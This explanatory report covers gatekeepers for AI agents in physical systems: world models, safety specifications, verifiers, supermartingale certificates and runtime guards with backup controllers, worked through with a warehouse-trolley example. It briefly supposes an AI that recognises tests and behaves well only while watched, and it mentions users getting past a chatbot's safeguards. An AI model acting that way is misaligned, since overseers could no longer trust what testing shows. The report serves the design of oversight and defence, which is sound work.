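# Gatekeepers for AI agents in physical systems: from toy simulators to real operation

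## What a gatekeeper is, and what a toy simulator leaves out

A gatekeeper is a system that allows an AI agent's behaviour only if that behaviour passes a check against a model of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe. The idea has roots in both AI safety and robotics. It is meant for cyber-physical systems, in which software reads sensors and acts on a physical process, such as a power grid, a factory line, a vehicle or a bioreactor. Researchers often try such checks first in a toy simulator, a simplified artificial environment, such as Minecraft or MuJoCo, whose rules and state are fully available to them. A check that works there relies on several conveniences that the physical world does not offer, and most of the disagreement about gatekeepers concerns how much they can still guarantee without those conveniences.

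This report follows *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) in treating an agent as a configured system made up of a model, the software that turns its outputs into actions, the environment those actions affect, and the person or institution that delegated the authority to act. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it observes. A gatekeeper sits between a proposed action and its execution.

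### One action, from proposal to refusal

An AI agent drives a motorised trolley across a warehouse floor at 2 m/s, straight towards a person who is standing still. The brakes can slow the trolley by 2 m/s². Stopping therefore takes one second at an average speed of 1 m/s, so the trolley covers 1.0 m. In general, the braking distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the deceleration. The trolley can stop in time only if the gap to the person is larger than this distance. If all these quantities were known exactly, the safety check would only have to compare the gap with the braking distance.

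This small example contains every part of a gatekeeper. The world model describes how the state of the environment changes, including in response to the agent's actions. Here it consists of a position, a speed and a line of arithmetic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that a world model should be able to answer queries about what would happen after a given output, in enough detail to express the safety requirement. The model can leave out irrelevant details such as the trolley's colour, but it must include the weight of the load, because a heavy load may lengthen the stop.

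The safety specification defines which states, or sequences of states, are acceptable. For the trolley, the gap to the person must stay above zero. In more complex settings, specifications usually limit the probability of an unacceptable outcome. One example is a cap on the chance that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the AI had done nothing. This example comes from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder.

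The verifier decides whether a policy or an action meets the specification according to the world model. If the verifier rejects it, a simple, trusted backup controller takes over. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), a paper on flight planning for urban aircraft, pairs each backup controller with a set of safe states that the system never leaves while that controller is running. For the trolley, the backup controller applies full brakes, and the set contains every state in which the trolley is standing still short of the person.

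Now suppose the gap is 2.4 m and the agent proposes to hold the trolley's speed for another half second. The world model predicts that the trolley will advance 1.0 m, leaving a gap of 1.4 m. Braking takes 1.0 m, so the trolley could still stop 0.4 m from the person, and the verifier approves. Half a second later, the agent proposes the same thing again. This time the predicted gap is 0.4 m, which is too short for the trolley to stop. The verifier refuses, and the backup controller brakes immediately, stopping the trolley 0.4 m from the person. The verifier had already checked this stop when it approved the first proposal, so the trolley can still stop safely whenever the verifier refuses a proposal.

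The check never looked inside the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee concerns the agent's output, so the agent itself can remain opaque. A gatekeeper can also do more than approve or reject an action. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of a company in this field, allows five outcomes: authorise the action, modify it, block it, fall back to something safer, or escalate to a human.

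### Two checks with the same name

Writers use "gatekeeper" for two checks that differ in what they examine and when, and a reader who moves between AI safety and robotics can easily confuse them.

The gatekeeper in Dalrymple's ARIA thesis checks certificates before deployment. A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a safety property of a model and is hard to find but easy to check. A powerful AI system searches for the certificate and a formally verified proof-checker confirms it, so nobody has to trust the AI system. In this approach, called static verification, the proof covers the whole policy by showing that, for every starting condition in some infinite family, the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated limit. For the trolley, the proof would cover every gap, speed and load within the operating conditions (the stated circumstances in which the safety claim should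 hold) and show that the agent's own policy always brakes in time.

In robotics, a gatekeeper is a runtime guard, which checks each action while the system is operating. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews an algorithm named gatekeeper. From the current state, it simulates a candidate trajectory in which the agent's controller runs for a while and a backup controller then takes over. The candidate passes only if the system stays within safe limits throughout and ends in a state that the backup controller can hold. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) places this module between the planner, which decides where to go, and the low-level controller, which moves the motors. When no new candidate passes, the machine continues on the last approved trajectory, which already ends in a safe state. The two verdicts on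 the trolley came from a runtime check of this kind.

A static verifier can run for days but has to cover every possible case, including those that will never arise, while a runtime guard only has to check the current case before it changes. Dalrymple recommends checking at runtime where a static proof over all possible cases would require exponential computation, meaning that the work multiplies with each added variable.

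Many proposals use both static and runtime verification. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes VeriGuard, in which designers specify the allowable policies offline and a monitor compares each action with them at runtime. Dalrymple and colleagues count static and runtime verification as parts of one family, and the ARIA thesis includes a backup policy for when verification of the main policy fails. The difference matters mostly for interpreting claims that a system is "verified", which may mean that a proof covers everything the agent could do or that a runtime check detected no problem in the last half second.

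### What Minecraft and MuJoCo give away

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and build in a world of cubic blocks. AI researchers like it because its tasks are open-ended. Zhu and Cai cite Voyager, a language-model agent that explored the game and built up a library of code for the skills it learned. MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine, a program that computes how jointed bodies move, collide and slide. In its standard benchmark tasks, a learning program has to make a simulated cheetah run, for example, or a one-legged robot hop.

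A major advantage of MuJoCo and Minecraft for someone building a gatekeeper is that the full state is available. In MuJoCo, the state is essentially a list of joint positions and velocities. In Minecraft, it includes the location of each block and the player's health. The agent may see only the screen image, but the researcher's verifier can read the state directly.

The rules are also exact, since the program that moves the simulated world can serve as the verifier's world model. A gatekeeper that predicts by calling the simulator makes no prediction errors, so an experiment run this way cannot show how the gatekeeper would perform with a wrong model. Its predictions are exact only for the simulated world. MuJoCo, for example, only approximates the friction and contact between a real foot and a real floor. Roboticists call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in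 reality the sim-to-real gap.

Toy simulators also leave out time pressure. A MuJoCo simulation moves forward only when a program requests the next step, so a verifier could spend an hour on a step that represents a few thousandths of a second. Minecraft ordinarily runs at twenty updates a second, but whoever controls the server can pause it. A researcher can save a state, try an action, restore the state and try another, thousands of times over. Failures do no real damage, since the program stands the hopping robot up again after a fall and a player who walks into lava reappears. Researchers can therefore let a gatekeeper fail enough times to estimate its failure rate reliably.

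In a toy simulator, the trolley check is trivial because the gap is stored in memory, the researcher chose the deceleration, and the program set the person's position.

### The same list on a grid and on a robot

A power grid has only some of these properties. Its operators have meters at many points but not all, and the readings contain errors and arrive late, so the control room works from a state estimate, the system's best guess at the grid's current physical state. The physics of current in a wire is well established, but the equipment attached to the wire changes. Dalrymple's list of energy problems for the ARIA programme includes keeping network models up to date as new rooftop solar panels appear. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment, even if a verifier has not finished its calculation. Operators cannot reset the grid to an earlier state, and a failed experiment can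 cut off real customers.

Even so, the grid is a relatively easy case. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications favour areas that are scientifically well understood and not too hard to measure. These are the areas where the least is lost in moving from a simulator to real operation.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system modelled on AI coding agents and identifies two things that software provides but the robot lacks. The first is a readable state. A coding agent can read its files exactly and in full, while the robot receives a stream of colour and depth images, each showing part of the scene for an instant, and has to assemble the full scene from them and remember it. The second is a signal of whether an action succeeded. A computer command returns a success or failure code when it ends, but a gripper returns no such code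 when it closes, and it may be holding the cup or the cup may have slipped.

The analysis by Wang and colleagues shows how much the evaluator's accuracy matters. Suppose a task has ten steps and each succeeds with probability 0.85. Without any checking, the whole task succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. Then suppose the system can make up to five attempts at each step, and an evaluator decides after each attempt whether to try again. By their formula, an evaluator that is always right, as one in a simulator can be, raises the success rate for the whole task above 99.9 per cent. One that is right nine times in ten raises it to about 82 per cent, and one that guesses at random lowers it to about 14 per cent. The formula assumes that every retry has the same odds of success. Wang and colleagues consider this cautious, because a good system learns from a failed attempt, but it also assumes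 that a failed attempt does no lasting damage, such as breaking the cup.

### Copies and undo

Digital environments are already data, so a copy can behave just like the original. A gatekeeper for a software agent can therefore run an action on the copy and look at the result instead of predicting it. Zhu and Cai describe OSWorld, which tests computer-using agents on 369 tasks inside a virtual machine that researchers can reset at will. Coding agents are even easier to check, because they work in an isolated environment, run tests and present a list of changes, and a programmer can often reverse any that turn out badly.

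Some digital actions can't be undone, such as sending a message, and a cancelled booking may go to somebody else within a minute. Zhu and Cai therefore say the important distinction, in any environment, is between state that someone can reset and live state whose effects spread to other people. In their view, a short call to a bank's live system can matter more than anything an agent does in a huge generated landscape.

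Physical actions mostly fall on the wrong side of that line, because rehearsing them requires a copy that someone has to build from measurements. *D-World* (2026) shows how much machinery this takes in a robot system. Its agents reconstruct the scene as a digital twin, a simulation of the real objects, and a gate checks the planned motion before the robot moves. During the movement, a monitor compares the measured positions of the robot's hand with the predicted ones and stops the motion if they differ too much. The robot continues to the next part of the plan without replanning only if the last part ran in full, the measurements matched the predictions within set tolerances, and the monitor raised no alert. In MuJoCo, the same code can produce both the prediction and the outcome, so the monitor would have no mismatch to detect.

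Only some physical actions can be undone, too. A robot can put a cup back on the shelf, but it cannot restore a broken one. Even stopping, the obvious safe choice for a software agent, may be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use, so they want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

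Or works through an example of a warehouse robot, much like the trolley, that shows what the exact version leaves out. The robot moves at 1.2 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so its braking distance, v²/(2b), is 0.45 m, but Or requires 0.95 m of clear floor. The extra half metre consists of 0.30 m that the robot covers during a quarter-second delay in sensing and control, and a 0.20 m safety margin. Together these make up more than half of the required distance, and a toy simulator needs neither, because its clock stops during sensing and control and it sees the state perfectly. Or's figure also assumes that the robot has already detected the person.

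### Where the views divide

There are three views on how much safety a gatekeeper can guarantee under these conditions. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI hold that people can audit a world model, build its uncertainty into it, and use a verifier to prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* restates the aim as verifying, within certain bounds, that an AI system's outputs conform to the specification. Defenders of the small runtime guard would check each action as it comes, keep a backup controller ready, and claim safety only within stated operating conditions. Sceptics reply that no model of an open world can guarantee safety, because harm may come from something the model omits, which a proof would not cover.

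The three differ on four points: how accurately engineers can model a physical system, whether the check has access to the system's true state and can finish in time, what tests in simulators and on hardware have shown, and whether to demonstrate gatekeepers first in physical sectors or in software.

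## The case for mathematical guarantees from an audited world model

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want developers of high-risk AI systems to meet a standard of evidence like the one for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors set out this position in 2024. The co-authors include the machine-learning researchers Joar Skalse and Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook. Dalrymple's ARIA thesis, from the same year, is a plan for building what they describe.

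### Why testing is not enough

Developers mostly check an AI model in two ways before release. In an evaluation, they give the model a fixed set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke its worst behaviour. Dalrymple objects that both cover only a finite sample. An unsafe answer proves that there is a problem, but finding none gives very little confidence about prompts outside the sample. Users can also build a model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, creating situations that no evaluator tried. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

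The same difficulty appears in physical systems, where it is easier to quantify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. It takes about three million failure-free miles to reach 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per million. The inference also assumes that later miles resemble the test miles. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, and the test would then no longer represent real driving conditions. This kind of evidence would also be useless for an AI system that could recognise a test and behaved well only while it lasted.

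Dalrymple and colleagues do not dismiss testing. They note, for example, that if two sensors each miss a pedestrian at most once in n cases and fail independently, they will both miss the pedestrian at most once in n² cases. But independence is an assumption about the world, and it fails if fog degrades both sensors at once.

Dalrymple wants the kind of guarantee that a static proof gives, which limits the chance of harm for each plausible starting condition rather than on average. Suppose a warehouse robot may face any of a thousand floor layouts and always hits somebody in exactly one of them. An evaluation that draws layouts at random would put its failure rate at about 0.1 per cent, so the robot would pass a threshold of 1 per cent. It would fail Dalrymple's condition, because the probability of harm in that one layout is 100 per cent.

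Trials alone cannot establish a claim about infinitely many conditions, so the evidence has to include a proof. A proof about physical harm needs a mathematical description of the physical setting. Without such a world model, a verifier can show how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not what those outputs will cause. Dalrymple and colleagues cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

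### Who writes the model and who checks it

Writing a full mathematical model of a power grid by hand would take experts a very long time, so Dalrymple would have AI systems do much of the work. Developers would adapt general-purpose models into several assistants. One would discuss the grid with engineers, another would read scientific papers, and another would work from measurements. They might extract equipment ratings from a spreadsheet, or detect that two data sources disagree and suggest a correction. Another assistant would help the people affected by the controller discuss its risks and benefits, and turn the result into a quantitative specification.

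Every contribution is a patch, a proposed change to a shared document. A version-control system, like those programmers use for code, records the patches. Humans audit all of them because the later steps take the model and the specification as given. If an assistant enters the wrong capacity for a power line and the reviewers miss it, even a flawless proof will rely on the wrong capacity. Dalrymple would therefore keep the modelling assistants at roughly human ability and have them write in a language that people can read.

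That language has to express two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may know the odds of an event, such as a transformer failing in a given year. In other cases they may know only a range, such as the lowest and highest plausible demand tomorrow, and have no basis for saying which values are more likely. Dalrymple wants models that can represent both, so that nobody has to invent odds.

Developers then train the controller much as they would in ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, but they also aim for a controller that a verifier can check. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, developers can add that situation to the training data.

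Another AI system then searches for a certificate for the trained controller, and the proof-checker examines the result. This system may be far more capable than any human mathematician. Dalrymple and colleagues say humans can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code. A faulty or hostile proof searcher could waste time, but it could not get a false proof past a correct checker. If the proof passes, representatives of the affected groups weigh the guaranteed limit on risk against the benefits and decide whether to deploy the controller.

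An alternative is to inspect the controller's neural network and work out what it will do. Dalrymple and colleagues don't rule this out, but they suspect that modelling the world will often be easier. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a policy that plays chess well is far more complicated.

Proponents also see a political advantage. A developer who has to write down a world model and a risk limit gives regulators and the public something specific to dispute. Governments or companies that distrust one another could check the same certificate, much as verification helped states agree on nuclear treaties.

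### A limit of one harm in ten thousand

Dalrymple gives an example of a formal specification, the cap on harm relative to doing nothing. Lightly simplified, it is:

E over ω of [ there is a person v with Harmed(v) in World(AI controller, ω) and not Harmed(v) in World(do nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

ω stands for one way of settling everything unknown, such as the weather, which components fail, and where people walk. For each ω, the world model runs twice, once with the AI controller in charge and once with the AI doing nothing. An ω counts as 1 if at least one person comes to harm in the first run but not in the second, and as 0 otherwise. E is the average of these values, weighted by how likely each ω is, so here it is a probability, which must be below one in ten thousand.

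Suppose that in a million equally likely draws of ω, doing nothing leads to harm in 500. An AI controller prevents all of those harms but injures someone in 150 other draws. This cuts the number of harmful draws by 70 per cent, but the controller fails the specification because its probability of causing new harm is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. A controller that prevents none of the 500 harms and causes no new ones scores zero and passes. The formula limits the harm an AI system adds without counting the harm it prevents, so Dalrymple's workflow includes separate criteria for success at the task.

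The formula also counts events rather than victims, so a draw with one injury weighs as much as a draw with a thousand. The limit means little until someone specifies the period a draw covers. If a draw covers one day and days are independent, a controller exactly at the limit would have about a 3.6 per cent chance of harming someone over a year.

How strict a comparison with doing nothing is depends on what "do nothing" means. On a power grid, if it means that nobody dispatches any power stations, the AI is compared with a blackout, and harm to a person whom the blackout would have harmed anyway never counts against it. A comparison with the grid's current operation would be much stricter. Nora Ammann (2026), who now directs the ARIA programme, keeps the comparison with doing nothing as an example in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0*.

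Someone also has to define "Harmed". Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to be manageable in narrow applications, especially if engineers define safety for the whole machine. A minimum distance between car and pedestrian is easy to state, for example, whereas nobody can write down exactly what counts as a vision system recognising a pedestrian correctly. They are more cautious about general-purpose systems, because a measurable stand-in for harm may track actual harm in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the stand-in.

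### A certificate worked by hand

Given a model and a specification, the remaining problem is to prove that the probability of failure is small without simulating every possible future. One kind of certificate for this is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value.

Suppose a machine has five states, numbered 0 to 4. State 0 is a safe shutdown, state 4 is a failure, and the machine never leaves either. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves up by one with probability 0.1 and down by one with probability 0.9. It starts in state 1.

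The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any state that is not unsafe, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

These conditions are enough to limit the probability of failure. Imagine a huge number of runs from the same starting state, each frozen if it reaches failure. By the third condition, the average of V across the runs can never rise above its starting value, however many steps pass. Now look at the runs after n steps. The failed ones each contribute at least 1 to the average, by the second condition, and the others contribute at least 0, by the first. So:

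P(failure within n steps) ≤ average of V after n steps ≤ V(start)

This holds for every n, so V(start) is an upper bound on the probability that the machine ever fails.

For the five-state machine, try V(k) = (1/9)^(4−k). Its values in states 0 to 4 are 1/6561, 1/729, 1/81, 1/9 and 1. The first two conditions clearly hold. For the third, a step up multiplies V by 9 and a step down divides it by 9, so the expected next value from states 1, 2 and 3 is:

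0.1 × 9V + 0.9 × V/9 = 0.9V + 0.1V = V

In state 0 the machine stays put and V does not change. All the conditions hold, and the probability of failure from state 1 is at most 1/729, or about 0.00137.

The exact probability, from the standard formula for a random walk between two barriers, is (9 − 1)/(9⁴ − 1) = 0.00122. The certificate slightly overstates the risk because V is still 1/6561 at safe shutdown, where the real risk is zero, but anyone can check it with a few lines of arithmetic, without knowing how its author found it. Even by the exact probability, the machine would fail a limit of 10⁻⁴. With two more states between the start and failure, the same method would give a bound of 0.000017, and the machine would pass.

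Suppose the engineers were wrong, and the real chance of a step up is 0.2. The probability of failure from state 1 is then (4 − 1)/(4⁴ − 1) = 0.0118, more than eight times the certified limit. The proof is still valid for the world model, but it does not apply to the real machine. There, the expected next value of V is 0.2 × 9V + 0.8 × V/9, or about 1.89V, so the third condition fails. The checker could not have detected the error because it took the figure of 0.1 from the world model.

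Dalrymple and colleagues want verifiers to allow for this kind of uncertainty. In their formal definition, a world model can return a set of probability distributions for what happens next, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. If the engineers know only that the chance of a step up is at most 0.2, they can use V(k) = (1/4)^(4−k) instead. The third condition holds for every chance from 0 to 0.2, even if the chance changes from one step to the next. The new bound is 1/64, or 0.0156, which is true of the real machine but eleven times weaker than the old bound, entirely because of uncertainty about a single number. The new bound is also false if the true chance is 0.3.

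A model may also be wrong only occasionally. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, that bound is 99 per cent over ten thousand steps but only 37 per cent over a million. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal, which keeps n small in each proof. But over a hundred periods of ten thousand steps, the overall bound is again 37 per cent unless people also use the renewals to correct the model.

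### Grading the three parts

A strong proof cannot make up for a weak model, so it helps to grade the two separately. Dalrymple and colleagues have a scale for each part of a gatekeeper, ordered by how much safety an approach would provide if it worked. The scales have different lengths, and a level 4 on one does not equal a level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
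|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests built on a template |
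| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states | An automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and humans audit | The same search, using the system's internal states too |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for safety in a comprehensive sense | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
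| 7 | – | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6, with a search aimed at likely failures first |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The five-state machine's verifier is at level 10 because the proof fits in a paragraph. The world model is at level 3 at best, and the figure of 0.1 could have passed an expert audit and still been wrong. Level 4 would rule out that kind of error, because a sound simplification allows everything the underlying physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that producing and verifying such models would take immense computation.

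Different parts of one world model can be at different levels. Engineers might model a car's sensors very rigorously but assume only that pedestrians will act within a broad set of behaviours. The verifier then has to show that the car is safe whichever of those behaviours occurs. This avoids the need for an accurate theory of pedestrians, but if the set is too broad, the car may have no safe way to move.

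For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above. A later version of Dalrymple's thesis for the ARIA programme sets a slightly lower threshold, aiming for world models at levels 2 to 4 and safety verification at levels 7 to 9. He widened the verification range because he was unsure whether AI could find full proofs for the systems of interest. At level 7, an estimate is certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computing time, so in practice it may be too low.

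### Certificates for neural controllers

Proofs may be hard to find partly because real systems have so many states. The five-state machine requires checking the third condition at only four states. A real vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states to check, and if a neural network does the steering, nobody can guess a suitable V by hand. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as V and try to prove that it meets the conditions everywhere. Ammann considers such neural certificates a promising alternative when a conventional proof of stability may be infeasible, as with a neural network that controls a power grid.

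In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how one leading tool checks such conditions. The user writes each condition as a formula that must be positive throughout a region, such as "V now minus V at the next step". The tool then takes a box of states and computes a linear function guaranteed to lie below the formula everywhere in the box. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to find. If that value is positive, the condition holds at every point in the box. If not, the tool splits the box and tries again, because the linear function fits more closely over a smaller region. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if the tool runs out of time, "unknown".

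The number of boxes becomes a problem as state variables are added. Cutting the range of each variable into 20 intervals produces 400 boxes for a system with two variables, 3.2 million for five and about ten trillion for ten. A drone that moves as a rigid body has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Tools save a great deal of work by splitting boxes only where necessary, but the number still grows steeply.

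In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a difficult class, systems that move continuously under random disturbance. Their certificate is the supermartingale from the five-state machine on a different scale. V is at most 1 at the start and at least β in unsafe states, and it falls in expectation until the system reaches its goal, so the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. They build the box-by-box bounds into training as a penalty that reaches zero only when the conditions hold in every box. When it does, the network needs no separate verification. They can also train a neural controller together with its certificate. Their method works on systems with up to five state variables, while the earlier work they cite on this class handled two, with a controller fixed in advance.

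For larger systems, Kong and colleagues drop the boxes and train the certificate on randomly sampled states. This scales to at least ten variables, but the guarantee is weaker. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. Taking more samples can make that part as small as they like, but they guarantee nothing inside it. On the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, the box method is at level 9 and the sampling method is closest to level 8. Sampling also shares some of the drawbacks that proponents see in testing, since "small" depends on how the researchers drew the samples, and a controller may steer the system into the region they missed. It is still a better use of samples than watching whole runs, because a violation of the third condition can show up at an ordinary state, long before anyone observes a rare failure.

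These figures cover only one class of system, but other recent work reports the same bottleneck. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as the main challenge in training a related certificate, a function that falls at every step until the system settles at its target. Its remedy is to limit how sharply the network's output can curve, which makes each box slightly slower to check but leaves far fewer boxes to check. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an "acute need for scalable solutions" in cyber-physical systems and calls for well-maintained software. A national grid has thousands of interacting parts, so a proof for one would have to break the problem into pieces, each with its own guarantee, and show that the guarantees combine.

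A certificate can also be used after deployment to detect that the model was wrong. V should fall or hold steady on average while the system runs, and if it keeps rising, some assumption behind the proof has failed. Dalrymple therefore recommends monitoring the quantities that a proof relies on. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes an experimental set-up for this idea, with 16 existing pairs of neural controllers and certificates for small systems, including a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task. The set-up leaves each controller and certificate unchanged and adds disturbances at three strengths, such as patches of terrain where the system slips up to half the time, or random twists that push the pendulum away from upright.

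## The case for a small runtime guard with a backup controller

A proof about a neural controller gets harder with every state variable, and engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the controller. An older approach from control engineering avoids both problems by adding a small guard that can overrule the main controller and a simple backup controller that can take over. Engineers put their effort into these two parts and prove nothing about the main controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, calls this arrangement run time assurance. The safety argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so that controller can be a human pilot or a neural network as complicated as its designers like, and engineers can swap in a better one without repeating the argument.

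### Why the trusted part should be small

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two views of AI in safety-critical systems. On the trustworthiness view, developers train, test and analyse the AI component until they have enough evidence to rely on it. On the dependability view, which Bloomfield and Rushby mostly take, engineers may rely only on components they understand almost completely. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so safety has to come from other components.

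The argument starts from the limits of testing, which is even less adequate for airliners than for autonomous cars. An airliner should have a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n is about even. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century.

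Regulators certify airliners anyway, because engineers know a great deal about a flight-control system before its first test. They have listed its hazards, derived requirements from them and checked the software against those requirements. If this work makes them 95 per cent confident that the system contains no dangerous fault, then after n hours without a failure, another 10n hours without one are likely. Manufacturers can also start with a small fleet. If it flies 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough to make a year without failures likely. That year's record can then support confidence in the second year.

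This shortcut depends on having good reasons to think the system is correct before anyone tests it. Engineers can have such reasons for a few pages of conventional software, but not for a trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore put the AI component behind a conventional guard and apply the aviation argument to the guard. They warn that checks and remedies can introduce failures of their own. A guard as complicated as the agent would need the same impossible amount of testing.

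### Simplex

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described as about twenty years old. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simpler baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module before the machine runs. The decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the baseline controller when the advanced controller's next action could put the machine in a state from which the baseline controller could not rescue it.

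A guard must check more than whether the next state is acceptable, because physical systems have inertia. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule against hitting walls, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They reserve the term "safe set" for states from which a given controller can keep satisfying the rule indefinitely.

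In the warehouse example, the trolley is moving at 2 m/s and its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s². The agent asks to accelerate at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second. In that time the trolley would travel 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s, and it would then need 2.1²/(2 × 2) = 1.1025 m to stop. Accelerating and then stopping would therefore take 1.3075 m. If the person is 1.4 m away, the guard allows the action. If the person is 1.3 m away, the guard refuses and brakes, and the trolley stops 0.3 m short of the person.

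A guard that checked only the next state would wrongly allow the acceleration in the second case, because the trolley would still be 1.095 m from the person after a tenth of a second. But the trolley would then need 1.1025 m to stop, so it would hit the person at about 0.17 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

The proof that this works is by induction. Suppose the trolley can stop in time now. The guard allows an action only if the trolley could still stop in time afterwards. Otherwise the guard brakes, which works because the trolley can already stop in time. Either way, the trolley can still stop in time at the next step, where the same reasoning applies. A trolley that starts at rest is therefore safe at every later step, whatever the agent asks for.

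The premises are that the brakes can slow the trolley at 2 m/s², the measured gap is correct, the guard finishes within its tenth of a second, and the person stays still. None of them concerns the agent. If the person might walk towards the trolley, the guard must assume a maximum walking speed and allow for it in every calculation.

The trolley's switching rule is one line of arithmetic, but the rule is harder to work out for machines with more complicated motion. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that if the equations of motion and the safety limits are all linear, engineers can compute a baseline controller and a switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. There is no direct method for nonlinear systems, which include most vehicles, and this has kept Simplex from spreading further.

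### Checking the plan instead of the backup controller

Mehmood and colleagues get around this by dropping the requirement that anyone certify the backup controller. In their version, black-box Simplex, the guard accepts an action only if it has a specific plan for recovering afterwards, and it checks that plan on the spot. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a whole sequence of commands that starts with the agent's command and ends somewhere the machine can remain, such as at a standstill.
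3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the machine stays within its limits throughout and can remain in the final state indefinitely, this sequence replaces the one in storage.
4. The machine carries out the first command of whichever sequence is now in storage, and the decision module deletes that command from the sequence.

The trolley is 1.4 m from the person, and the new sequence is to accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake to a standstill. This sequence passes the check, so the trolley accelerates. A tenth of a second later the gap is 1.195 m, and the agent proposes to accelerate again. That would move the trolley another 0.215 m, leaving it 0.98 m from the person but needing 1.21 m to stop, so the new sequence fails. The decision module continues with the old sequence, whose next command is to brake, and the trolley stops about 9 cm from the person.

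The induction now runs over the stored plan. The first stored plan is safe, and the decision module only ever replaces it with another safe plan, so there is always a safe plan in storage. A backup controller that is faulty, freezes or answers too late can't make the stored plan unsafe, because the machine just continues with the old plan. The trusted part now contains only the decision module and its model of the machine, and both have to be correct.

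The decision module has to compute more at runtime than in the original Simplex. If the model contains uncertainty, the module has to compute every state the machine might reach instead of running a single simulation. For seven simulated robots with uncertain positions and speeds, Mehmood and colleagues computed these states in about two milliseconds on a laptop.

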